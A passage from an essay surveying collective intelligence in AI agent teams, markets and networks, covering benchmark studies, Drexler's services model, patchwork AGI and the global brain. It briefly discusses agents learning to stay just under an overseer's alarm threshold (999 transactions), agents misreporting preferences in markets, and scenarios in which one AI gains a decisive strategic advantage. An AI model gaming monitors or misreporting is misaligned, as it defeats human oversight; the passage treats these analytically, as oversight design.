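| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
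| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check an inventory that all the agents could see. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

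Kim and colleagues also report that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse, because there is less room for improvement and coordination takes as much work as before. The table roughly fits this pattern, except that decentralised teams did 5.6% better on the office tasks than a single agent that was already well above 45%.

The exact figure of 45% is uncertain. In the regression, the predicted benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success in standardised units, and 45% is the point at which this equals zero. But the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark.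 A separate term holds up most clearly after that correction, but it shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that mistakes caused, based on logs of what the agents did, and are not failure rates. Single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks on average and independent teams at 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2. Independent teams also had a handicap, because the program that joined their agents' answers neither compared them nor took a vote.

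The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success on configurations it has not seen. The AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already explain 36%, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated add very little. The regression is better at ranking the options, and correctly predicts the best architecture in 87% of unseen cases, against 20% for a random guess. It is useful for choosing a design for a familiar sort of task, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a much larger team could do, because most of the teams tested had no more than four agents.

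### Long tasks and fresh starts

Language models make more mistakes as the text they have to keep in view gets longer, a weakness of the single agents in these comparisons that teams can avoid. Anchan and Sen argue that much of the disagreement about AI teams comes from ignoring this. Some theorists have proved that a single agent with the same information can't do worse than a team that passes messages, because a message can lose information but never add any. Their proof holds for an agent that handles long texts as accurately as short ones.

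A team that works in relay has a different problem, because information may be lost whenever one agent summarises its work for the next. Anchan and Sen illustrate the trade-off with an agent that has to reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step. In their illustrative numbers, a single agent's chance of a mistake rises from about 1% at the first step to 19% at the hundredth, while each handoff has about a 2% chance of failure. If a fresh agent takes over after every five steps, the relay gets a ledger of ten transactions entirely right 85% of the time, compared with 84% for the single agent. For a hundred transactions, the relay succeeds 16% of the time and the single agent about once in 50,000 attempts.

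Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for a real model on a task of this kind. From those measurements they predicted that the relay would start to outperform the single agent at about ten steps. The relay did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested only one model on one task, and they didn't test lengths below ten steps, where they predicted the single agent would do better.

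A relay of this kind passes the best-member test, but its members contribute nothing distinctive, because each is the same model with a fresh context window. A single agent that periodically summarised its own work and deleted the rest would get the same benefit, and researchers have built agents that do this. The gain counts as collective intelligence only if we treat the agent before the deletion and the agent after it as two agents.

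### Small teams and large ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran copies of one fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips or writing a proof that a computer can check. A scoring program graded every attempt. In a team of ten, the agents had no roles or manager, and each worked separately but could read and post notes on a shared forum.

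On 8 of the 12 tasks, the average team scored higher than the best of ten agents working alone. Both groups had the same model, time and number of agents, so the difference must come from what the agents shared. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether groups of identical models can achieve more than their members, and attribute much of the gain in today's AI teams to parallel work. These results suggest that such groups can, at least when their work is scored reliably.

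In the forum posts, agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, under short tags such as WIN and FAIL, and others built on the successes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's improved solution within ten minutes. This is nearly the opposite of the discussions that Pappu and colleagues studied, because agents can tell from the score who is right and don't have to compromise.

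Scores did not keep rising with team size. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64, and lower than the best of ten separate teams of ten. They explain the second result with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten tries will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.51 above it. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should reach about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should reach about 92. A single team of 100 gets only one try, so its expected score is just the average for teams of that size.

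Copying may explain why that average fell. It spreads good ideas quickly in a small team but can lead a large team to settle on one approach too early. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) describes a design meant to prevent this, in which each agent reads what the others have claimed and must then declare a different approach. The evidence about team size is thin, however. Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times. In the biggest teams, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, which would make older discoveries easy to miss.

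They also found that, on three tasks, teams with a manager that assigned all the work did worse than agents who never communicated, because workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn from each other. In the scaling study, however, centralised teams did better than other kinds of team on the financial tasks. The two results are compatible if a manager helps mainly when someone can see in advance how to divide the work. Nobody knows beforehand which change will speed up a program, so a manager has little to assign.

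### The 950-agent enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the find as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

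The number of agents does not show that they were a collective intelligence. Searching a database is easy to divide, and 950 agents working for 21 hours do as much as one agent working for about two years and three months. If each agent searched a share of the data and one of them found the pattern, the others saved time but contributed nothing to the idea. The result would be evidence of collective intelligence if one agent had noticed something odd, a second had linked it to another family of viruses, and a third had ruled out an error, and no single agent could have done all three.

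It is also unclear who belonged to the group. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen scientist, who said that the Copenhagen team had already given Claude its own research and that Anthropic's finding matched it. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

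If Mestre is right about the guidance, the people who chose where to look belonged to the group and were perhaps its best members. The test would then have to compare the whole group with those people working alone. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the instructions its staff gave and repeating the search with 950 agents that cannot see one another's results.

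## General intelligence spread across a market or network of AI systems

Each of the teams described so far had a single owner, who chose its members and gave them a task. General intelligence might also arise in a network that nobody designed as a whole. Suppose thousands of firms each run an AI system that does one thing well, such as translating contracts or reading X-rays, and these systems can hire one another. If the network could do almost everything a person can, but no single system could, only the network as a whole would have general intelligence.

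### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler describes an influential version of this idea, "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). These services are a growing collection of systems that each perform some task for a person or another system. Some coordinate other services, and some develop new ones.

Drexler argued that AI will gradually automate its own development, because it will gradually automate human tasks and developing AI consists of such tasks. This requires many tools that speed up research, but no system that modifies itself. He was arguing against the picture of a single agent that rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. A service can also draw on a great deal of knowledge without having any aims in the world. For example, a translation system might use expert knowledge of psychology and chemistry, but its task would still end with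 the translated text.

Drexler expected that people would probably build a general, self-directed agent unless someone actively prevented it, but argued that such agents "offer no compelling value", because a full range of services could do everything useful that they could. Drexler also warned that services might interact in ways that make the whole behave like an agent, even if nobody intended it.

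The main argument for many services is specialisation. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, which require largely different knowledge. A single system that did all four would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

Drexler's most striking evidence is a translation model from 2017 in which one component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. During training, the experts specialised in different aspects of language without being assigned roles. The example shows that dividing labour is useful, but because all the experts were parts of one model, it supports a single general system just as well as a market of separate ones.

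A collection of services also needs a way to handle unfamiliar tasks. Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. To find a service, software represents the task as a list of numbers and looks for services with similar lists. If a request to translate a rare dialect falls into a gap between tiles, a service that develops other services can take the nearest translator and train it further. The first user waits longer and pays more, but later users can use the new translator.

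This ability to fill gaps affects whether the collection counts as general. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would be general, because human intelligence is itself mostly narrow expertise. A large enough collection could meet a definition of AGI that requires only average human performance on most tasks. It would fail ARC Prize's definition, which requires learning new skills as efficiently as people do, unless it could also add new experts quickly.

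### Singleton, multipolar, ecosystem or upper bound

Whether a network can last depends on whether one member can take it over. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a Japanese paper from 2018, sorts the long-term outcomes into four scenarios:

- *Singleton*: one superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means that it has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.
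- *Multipolar*: such an advantage is technically possible, but treaties or competition between agents prevent any of them from gaining it.
- *Ecosystem*: AI stops improving before any agent can gain such an advantage. Many agents depend on one another, and people depend on them so heavily that nobody can switch the whole system off, as with the power grid.
- *Upper bound*: machines that people design never reach human ability or learn to operate without human instructions.

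Six constraints determine which scenario comes about. Two concern an agent's design, namely how autonomous it can become and whether it can improve its own structure. Two are physical: how much computation a given amount of energy allows, and how long it takes to develop better hardware. The last two, which apply to agents that compete with one another, are the most relevant to networks.

Takahashi argues that a modest advantage in computing power rarely brings control, because in many problems the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If predicting one more move takes ten times as much computation, an agent with 1,000 times its rivals' computing power can predict only three more moves than they can. Takahashi concludes that an agent needs overwhelming superiority to be safe from its rivals, although an agent that gains a lead by luck might make it permanent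 before the others catch up.

Distance is the other constraint. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, so an agent spread over the planet cannot react as a whole to local events as quickly as a nearby rival can. It could run copies of itself everywhere, but copies that act without waiting for one another may make conflicting decisions.

These are reasons to expect many agents instead of one ruler, but they do not show that the agents will be specialists or that the network will be more capable than its members. An ecosystem could consist of a thousand general AIs with the same abilities. Takahashi allows for ecosystems of subhuman, human-level or superhuman agents, and treats the multipolar scenario as an ecosystem of superintelligences in which one might still win. The upper-bound scenario no longer fits mathematics, where AI models have found proofs that human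 experts had failed to find, but it could still hold for other abilities.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Patchwork AGI is an ecosystem whose members are not general but which is general as a whole. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argue that AGI may first appear in this form. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

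1. AI systems have uneven skills, and different systems are good at different things.
2. For most tasks, a specialised system is cheaper than the most capable general one.
3. Agents can find one another, exchange work and pay for it.
4. General ability may therefore appear in the network before any single system has it.

They illustrate this with a financial report that no single agent can produce. Agent A takes the request and plans the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses these figures and the market news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

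The example explains the division of labour clearly, but the agents' lack of certain skills is an assumption. A single agent today can search, read documents and run code. In the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, teams with a lead agent did far better than single agents on financial tasks, even though all the agents had the same tools. Dividing a task can help even when the members have identical skills, so a team's success does not show that their skills were complementary.

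### Whether the gaps are in different places

Tomašev and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that models can reason at PhD level on hard problems and make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They add that most models could not complete software tasks that take people longer than about three hours. That limit is out of date, since by late 2026 agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their ability is still uneven.

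A network can make up for one model's weakness only if another member doesn't share it, and language models often have the same weaknesses. Many struggle with pictures, for example, so if one model misreads a picture, passing it to another may not help. Even models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answers.

Tomašev and colleagues have a better source of complementary skills in the different tools, data and step-by-step procedures that developers give agents. A procedure that helps in one field may hinder in another. Two agents that run the same model can therefore do different things. One might have access to a hospital's records and the other permission to trade shares. But the first agent is intelligent enough to trade and lacks only permission, which its owner could obtain.

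*Position* (2026) offers a more theoretical reason to prefer specialists. It argues from the "no free lunch" theorem that agents with different built-in biases can divide up the tasks people care about. The theorem is as weak a limit here as it is on superintelligence, because whether one system can handle all human tasks depends on how much those tasks have in common.

### One general model, good and cheap enough

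The most serious objection concerns the second premise. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It compares two imaginary economies. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion because every system is built from scratch. In the other, a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs the same in both, but automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion in the first economy and about $1.1 trillion in the second.

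The model that everyone starts from is then the general one, and specialists are modified copies of it. The cost of training such models limits their number, so a few companies would supply the models for most of the network. Even if the agents had thousands of owners, they might share the faults of those few models.

The post accepts that specialists may be cheaper to run. A company that needs only translation can shrink a general model until it does little else, while work such as running a company may need all the generality available. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per contract, and a specialist costs $9,000 to make and 1 cent per contract to run. The specialist pays for itself after 100,000 contracts, but only if its extra mistakes are rare, harmless or easy to catch. If the general model gets 1% of contracts wrong, the specialist gets 5% wrong and each mistake costs $5, the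 average cost per contract, including mistakes, is 15 cents for the general model and 26 cents for the specialist.

Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain in use even if the best models become much cheaper, because specialists could become cheaper still. This is plausible, but it is a claim about prices. If one general model can do every task and companies use specialists only to save money, AGI already exists in that model and did not first emerge from the network.

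Agents in 2026 mostly fit the foundation-model picture. In a swarm such as Kimi K2.5's, one model directs the sub-agents, and the 950 agents in Anthropic's enzyme search all ran Claude. The agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, also run on general models. Even in an experimental market built around specialists, the agents are general models to which the experimenters add "skills", which are packages of instructions, documentation and helper scripts. These packages are easy to copy, so the agents remain specialists only while their owners keep the packages private.

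The cost argument holds up better than the argument from missing abilities. Most of the agents in that market run on small, cheap models, and the agent that wins a job can choose how powerful a model to use for it. Cheap general models are therefore filling much of the role that Drexler gave to purpose-built specialist systems.

### Finding and paying other agents

For the third premise, Tomašev and colleagues point to shared technical standards. Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different developers communicate. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive late or not at all. But the network could grow faster than people's ability to oversee it if standards make connecting agents very easy.

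A buyer has to judge an agent's work as well as find the agent. In the financial example, Agent A would need to notice if Agent C had confused revenue with profit. An orchestrator that could plan any task, choose the right agents and catch their mistakes would itself need a good deal of general intelligence. This makes it doubtful that a network could become general while all its members remained narrow.

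Tomašev and colleagues reply in part that a network may not need a central orchestrator, since agents can hire one another directly. Many agents would then share the planning, each knowing what help it needs next. People might also fill some gaps. If agents set the goals and coordinated the work themselves, hiring people only for narrow jobs such as inspecting a building, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense.

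Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the network becomes generally intelligent before a single model does. When developers improve a general-purpose model, every agent that runs on it improves too, which helps the network, but the model also gets closer to general intelligence on its own.

### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

A company can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network, and general ability could build up in one gradually. It could also appear suddenly, if someone introduced software that was much better at matching tasks to agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the main criterion should be whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, in enough different areas to count as general. They suggest watching three things:

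- how complex the tasks are that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable clusters form in which agents exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores"

The main criterion extends the best-member test from a team to a whole network. It is harder to apply to a network because the membership keeps changing as owners copy, delete and replace agents. It also requires testing each member on its own, which owners may refuse to allow. Clusters of agents that communicate heavily with one another would be easier to observe, but they are weaker evidence because agents that only exchanged spam would also form them.

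The agents might also behave differently once they knew what the overseers were measuring. For instance, if an alarm went off at 1,000 transactions a minute, agents might learn to stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend hidden and changing thresholds, as in financial audits.

### Two million agents on MoltBook

MoltBook has over two million AI agents, which write posts, comment and vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Superminds Test* to find out whether collective intelligence arises by itself in a very large population. In April 2026 or earlier, they added agents that looked like ordinary members and had them post tasks, but did not steer the discussion that followed.

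The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems in many subjects. To test whether agents combine information, Li and colleagues also posted 103 school mathematics problems with the necessary facts in separate comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years. One comment said he played 40 games a year, and another said he scored 21 points a game. An agent that read the post and both comments could multiply the three numbers and get 3,360. In the simplest task, continuing a count, an agent only had to read the last number and write the next.

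| Task | Posts | Posts with no replies | Results where agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 discussions reached the right answer |
| Problems with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were right |

The discussions reached the right answer on 0.14% of the exam questions. Two models that many MoltBook agents use, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 7.0% and 15.7% when they worked alone. Nearly all of this gap comes from questions that nobody discussed, which count as failures.

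The 35 questions that drew comments allow a fairer but less certain comparison of ability. The discussions got three of them right (8.6%), GPT-5.2 got five (14.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven (20.0%). Differences this small could be due to chance. In another part of the study, GPT-5.2 got only three of the same 35 questions right without help, the same number as the discussions.

The comments are clearer evidence that the agents were not reasoning together. About 76.5% of them were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise or expressions of interest, and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning. Li and colleagues removed any explicit answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models as hints. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

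Agents could usually combine the scattered facts once they tried. Their failure to try extended beyond the planted posts, since ordinary discussions on MoltBook rarely lasted more than one round of replies. Popular posts attracted more agents, but they mostly replied to the post rather than to each other.

These results refute the idea that capable agents will become collectively intelligent just because there are enough of them. They provide little evidence about networks that give agents a reason to cooperate, because no agent on MoltBook was assigned to answer or rewarded for a right answer. The forum format was probably not the obstacle, since the successful teams that Wang and colleagues tested also communicated through a forum. Those agents all had the same task, and a program scored their attempts.

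MoltBook is also a poor test of complementary skills. Its agents run on general models, so there may be few exam questions that one agent could answer only with another's help. A fairer test of the patchwork hypothesis would use agents with different tools or private data and pay them for useful work.

### Markets where agents trade

AI agents can already find one another, bargain and agree on a price. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* had Claude agents buy and sell employees' belongings. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that the 69 participants each had $100 to spend and that the agents posted more than 500 listings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

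Anthropic ran several versions of the market. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026), people whose agents used more advanced models got better deals, and those who lost out did not seem to notice. A market whose customers cannot tell good agents from bad ones may not reward the good ones. The agents traded existing goods, not skills, so the project did not test whether trade makes a group more capable.

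*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market that more closely matches patchwork AGI. Its 25 agents combine five language models with five skills, such as data science or handling documents, and trade work on 234 real tasks from existing benchmarks. An agent that receives a task posts it, other agents submit secret bids, and the first agent chooses a bid based on price, reputation and proposed method.

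The reward for a task depends on how much a standard model would spend on it and how often such a task succeeds. For a contract covering *B* units of work, it is

*B* × *m* × *c* / *s*,

where *c* is the standard cost of one unit, *s* is the success rate and *m* is a markup of 5. For ten units that cost 2 cents each and succeed half the time, the reward is 10 × 5 × 0.02 / 0.5 = $2. The agent that does the work pays its own computing costs, so it earns more if it can manage with a cheaper model.

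The buyer inspects the result and pays between half the agreed price and all of it. Underpaying saves the buyer money immediately, but other agents can see a record of it. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, so profitable habits spread.

Liu and colleagues found that trade produced a surplus, although disputes over payment persisted. Some agents came to act mainly as buyers and others mainly as workers, and pairs of agents formed relationships in which they hired each other. Nobody had assigned these roles, which supports the idea that a division of labour can arise in a market by itself. Small changes to the rules also had unexpected effects on the whole market.

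However, the rules did not let agents do their own tasks, so they had to trade even when hiring another agent was a bad idea. The surplus therefore does not show that the market could do more than its best member. To find out, researchers could give each agent the whole set of tasks and the market's total budget, then count the tasks that only the market completes. Repeating the test with one much stronger general model in the market would show whether the other agents still had anything to sell.

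Other experiments suggest that agents trade too readily. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used AI agents to recreate an experiment originally run with people, in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. About 50% to 60% of human sellers took part, while participation among agents was often close to 100%. Trade among agents was also concentrated on fewer sellers. Some agents kept selling at a loss, and some kept buying when they would have earned more by staying out, so a high level of trade does not necessarily mean that a market of AI agents is useful.

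Some participants can also lose even when average results are good. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) simulated a shopping market and found that a method for matching products to agents produced an average gain of 19.44 points, against roughly zero for random allocation. The method still left 15.6% of agents worse off than if they had made no deal, down from 50.3%. In one round, an agent that the method had harmed could have gained 33.6 points by misreporting what it wanted. If agents learn to misreport, the market will have worse information for matching products to agents.

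Auctions raise a similar problem. Suppose one agent would gain $10 from a job and another $8, and the winner pays its own bid. The first agent might bid only $6 to keep more of the gain, and lose to the second agent's bid of $7. The job then goes to the agent that gains less from it, and $2 of possible value is lost. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines how large these losses can get. If the agents' values are independent, the auction is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 86%, of the best possible total value. This guarantee approaches 100% when the strongest few bidders value the job about equally.

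The paper also proves that a platform can protect its market by excluding weak bidders or by entering its own model, which sets a price the others must beat. If the platform's model is a capable general one, specialists will win only the jobs they can do better or more cheaply. The number of such jobs would directly measure how much the network still depends on its specialists.

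## The global brain and planetary intelligence

The global brain is the idea that people, computers and networks together form, or will form, one planet-wide thinking system. Unlike a market of AI agents, it includes people among its working parts, and it resembles the "global mind" and "hive mind" on Kelly's list. Writers use the name for three different claims:

- The *metaphor* compares the internet with a brain, because both carry signals between a great many connected parts.
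- The *processing claim* is that people and machines already handle information together as one system, and so solve problems that none of them could solve alone.
- The *forecast* is that this system will become a single agent with goals of its own.

Three claims about the global brain are easy to confuse but need separate evidence, since the internet can resemble a nervous system without having any goals. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) calls the idea a "metaphor" for the network, then adds that the network can be seen as making decisions and discovering new ideas. Elsewhere, Heylighen describes humanity as "a single superorganism".

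### Organisms, encyclopaedias and the noosphere

Heylighen's review sorts the idea's history into three traditions. Organicists compare society with a living body. In the nineteenth century the philosopher Herbert Spencer listed many similarities, such as growth and an increasing division of labour. But he thought the comparison failed for the mind, because an animal's consciousness is concentrated in a small part of its body, whereas a society's is spread over all its members. Faster communication doesn't answer this objection, because people who exchange more messages still have separate minds.

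Encyclopaedists wanted to collect the world's knowledge in one place. In 1935 Paul Otlet, a Belgian founder of information science, imagined machinery that would record everything as it happened and let anyone read it on a screen from an armchair. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date. He called it a "complete planetary memory" and expected it to give humanity a common purpose and lead to world peace. Wikipedia has since come close to the memory he described without bringing peace, which suggests that shared knowledge is not enough to give people a common purpose.

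Emergentists expect a higher level of consciousness. The best known is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, who wrote of a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth that would unite into a kind of super-consciousness. Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a new level of organisation appears at about ten billion parts. They took this to be the number of neurons in a brain and nearly the number of people on Earth. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. Even a closer match would be weak evidence, because what neurons can do depends on how they are connected.

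Analogy is therefore enough to support the metaphor. Heylighen also used the metaphor to suggest designs for a better network.

### How the network would learn

Heylighen's main complaint about the emergentists is that they never explain how a global brain would come about. Heylighen's own mechanism has four parts.

The first is a web whose links change with use. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, borrowed the rule from neuroscience that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are often active together. On the web, a link would grow stronger when many people followed it and weaker when few did. If readers often went from page A to page B and then to page C, software would try a direct link from A to C and keep it if people used it. Heylighen and Bollen tested the rule on a web of randomly connected words, which users' choices gradually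 reorganised by meaning.

The second part is a search method called spreading activation. Heylighen and Bollen imagine someone whose dog keeps licking a mirror. The useful document is about animals that touch glass, and it may not contain the words "dog", "licking" or "mirror". Suppose each of these words starts with one unit of activation and passes some of it to a related word, so that "animal" gets 0.8, "touching" 0.6 and "glass" 0.5. If each related word passes half of its activation to the document, the document scores 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.95. A document on dog breeding connected only to "animal" scores 0.4, so the search ranks the useful document higher even if it contains none of the original words.

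The third part applies the same process to people and programs. In *Challenge Propagation*, Heylighen defines a challenge as anything that prompts an agent to act, and describes how a network can deal with challenges too complex for any one agent. For example, a farmer sends a photograph of a diseased plant to a neighbour, who recognises a fungus but doesn't know the treatment and forwards the question to a chemist. If the answer helps, the farmer and the neighbour will probably use the same route next time.

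The last part is a shared memory that coordinates people without a manager. When someone leaves a Wikipedia article unfinished, for example, the gaps prompt other people to fill them. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, and ants do something similar when they follow and reinforce one another's scent trails. Contributors also lose little by sharing, because they keep the knowledge they give away. Heylighen argues that this removes much of the usual problem of free riders, who benefit from a group's work and contribute nothing.

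Some of these parts are now ordinary technology, since search engines and recommendation systems learn from what people click. The evidence that they add up to a planetary intelligence is much weaker. The word experiment was small, and the Global Brain Institute's *Challprop*, a framework for simulating the whole process, is a research project. Strengthening links as people use them can also spread mistakes, because a false story that people enjoy attracts as many clicks as a true one.

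The model also counts the network as successful when its members satisfy their own needs. Because it gives the network no goals beyond those of its members, it supports the processing claim but not the forecast.

### Markets, bureaucracies and culture

If processing information together is enough for intelligence, bureaucracies and markets were artificial intelligences long before computers existed. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that machines, bureaucracies and markets all take in more information than a person could handle and produce decisions that are hard to predict or explain. They do this by reducing the world to a few standard inputs, such as prices, boxes on a form or the pixels of an image.

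DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key* gives an example based on the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek. A company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone processes lithium, only what it costs. If a mine floods, the price rises and thousands of companies use less lithium, though most of them never hear about the flood. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), DeLong calls institutions such as markets "slow-AI" systems, though he grants that they are not AI in the usual sense.

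The computer scientist Joanna Bryson went further in 2018, writing that "superintelligence describes human culture perfectly". She argues that a superintelligence is supposed to learn how to learn, so that its knowledge compounds, and that human culture already does this. She concludes that we should worry less about a future machine competing with us than about how AI changes what governments and companies can do now.

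Whether culture is superintelligent depends on what it is compared with. Humanity as a whole can do far more than any one person. It less clearly meets the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who compare a superintelligence with a very large organisation of experts. Humanity has plenty of experts, but they are not well coordinated, and adding people to a problem often doesn't speed up the solution much.

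A stronger objection is that institutions fail at things a single mind does easily. Danzig's own list of their faults includes brittleness and a lack of common sense. An automated telephone menu may have no option for an unusual problem that a child could understand in a minute. A market that sets the price of a Rembrandt can't identify what the painting shows.

An institution gets its general intelligence from its members. A company can hold a conversation because its employees can, and Danzig notes that senior officials add conceptual thought to a bureaucracy. If we don't count the members' general abilities, a market or a bureaucracy is superhuman at a few tasks and useless at most others, much like a chess engine.

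The comparison with machines is also less convincing now. Danzig grouped machines with markets partly because both found correlations without forming concepts, which was a common view of AI in 2022. Markets still work much as they did, but that description is hard to apply to the AI models that have since proved long-standing conjectures. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares AI with markets without relying on this view. It argues that large models, like markets and state bureaucracies, reorganise information that people have produced and so help to coordinate society on a large scale.

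Observation supports the claim that particular systems process information beyond any individual's capacity. Prices draw on knowledge that no central planner has, and no single person could have written Wikipedia. The claim that the whole planet forms one such system is weaker, because nobody has measured whether markets, states and the web achieve more together than they would as separate systems that affect one another.

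### Intelligence as a planetary process

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, approach the subject from astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. They define planetary intelligence as "the acquisition and application of collective knowledge, operating at a planetary scale", and add that this knowledge must be part of how the planet's systems work. They describe four stages:

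1. In an *immature biosphere*, life exists but has little influence on the planet. Earth was at this stage until about 2.5 billion years ago.
2. In a *mature biosphere*, life helps to regulate the planet, for example by keeping oxygen in the air.
3. In an *immature technosphere*, technology changes the planet without anyone intending it. This is Earth today.
4. In a *mature technosphere*, a civilisation deliberately keeps both itself and the biosphere stable.

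They also propose five criteria for planetary intelligence. The planet's behaviour must be *emergent*, meaning it doesn't appear in any part alone. Information must flow through *networks*. The information must have *meaning* for the system, as a trail of sugar does for a bacterium that swims along it. The planet must be a *complex adaptive system*, whose parts create large patterns that in turn influence the parts. Finally, it must be *autopoietic*, meaning it keeps producing the conditions it needs to continue.

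Today's Earth fails the last criterion because industry is damaging the climate it depends on. Frank and colleagues therefore rate the present planet as less intelligent than the Earth before humans. They do so even though it now has science and the internet, so their measure doesn't capture problem-solving in the usual sense.

They express the problem of stability with a ratio from a climate model that Frank helped to develop:

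γ = *S* × *P* × *N* / (*B* × Δ*T*).

Here *S* is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, *P* is emissions per person, *N* is the largest population the planet can support, *B* is the natural birth rate and Δ*T* is the warming that civilisation can tolerate. Suppose a population of *N* would warm the planet by 0.04°C a year, the birth rate is 1% a year and civilisation can tolerate 2°C. Then γ = 0.04 / (0.01 × 2) = 2. Frank and colleagues associate values of γ above 1 with an unstable civilisation and values below 1 with a sustainable one.

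A low γ doesn't require intelligence, however. A small population without industry would have one even if it knew nothing about carbon dioxide. To show planetary intelligence, a civilisation would have to lower γ because it understood the danger.

The protection of the ozone layer is the closest example of planetary intelligence so far. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and industry stopped using most of the chemicals responsible. Frank and colleagues call this only "nascent" because individuals and separate governments made the decisions.

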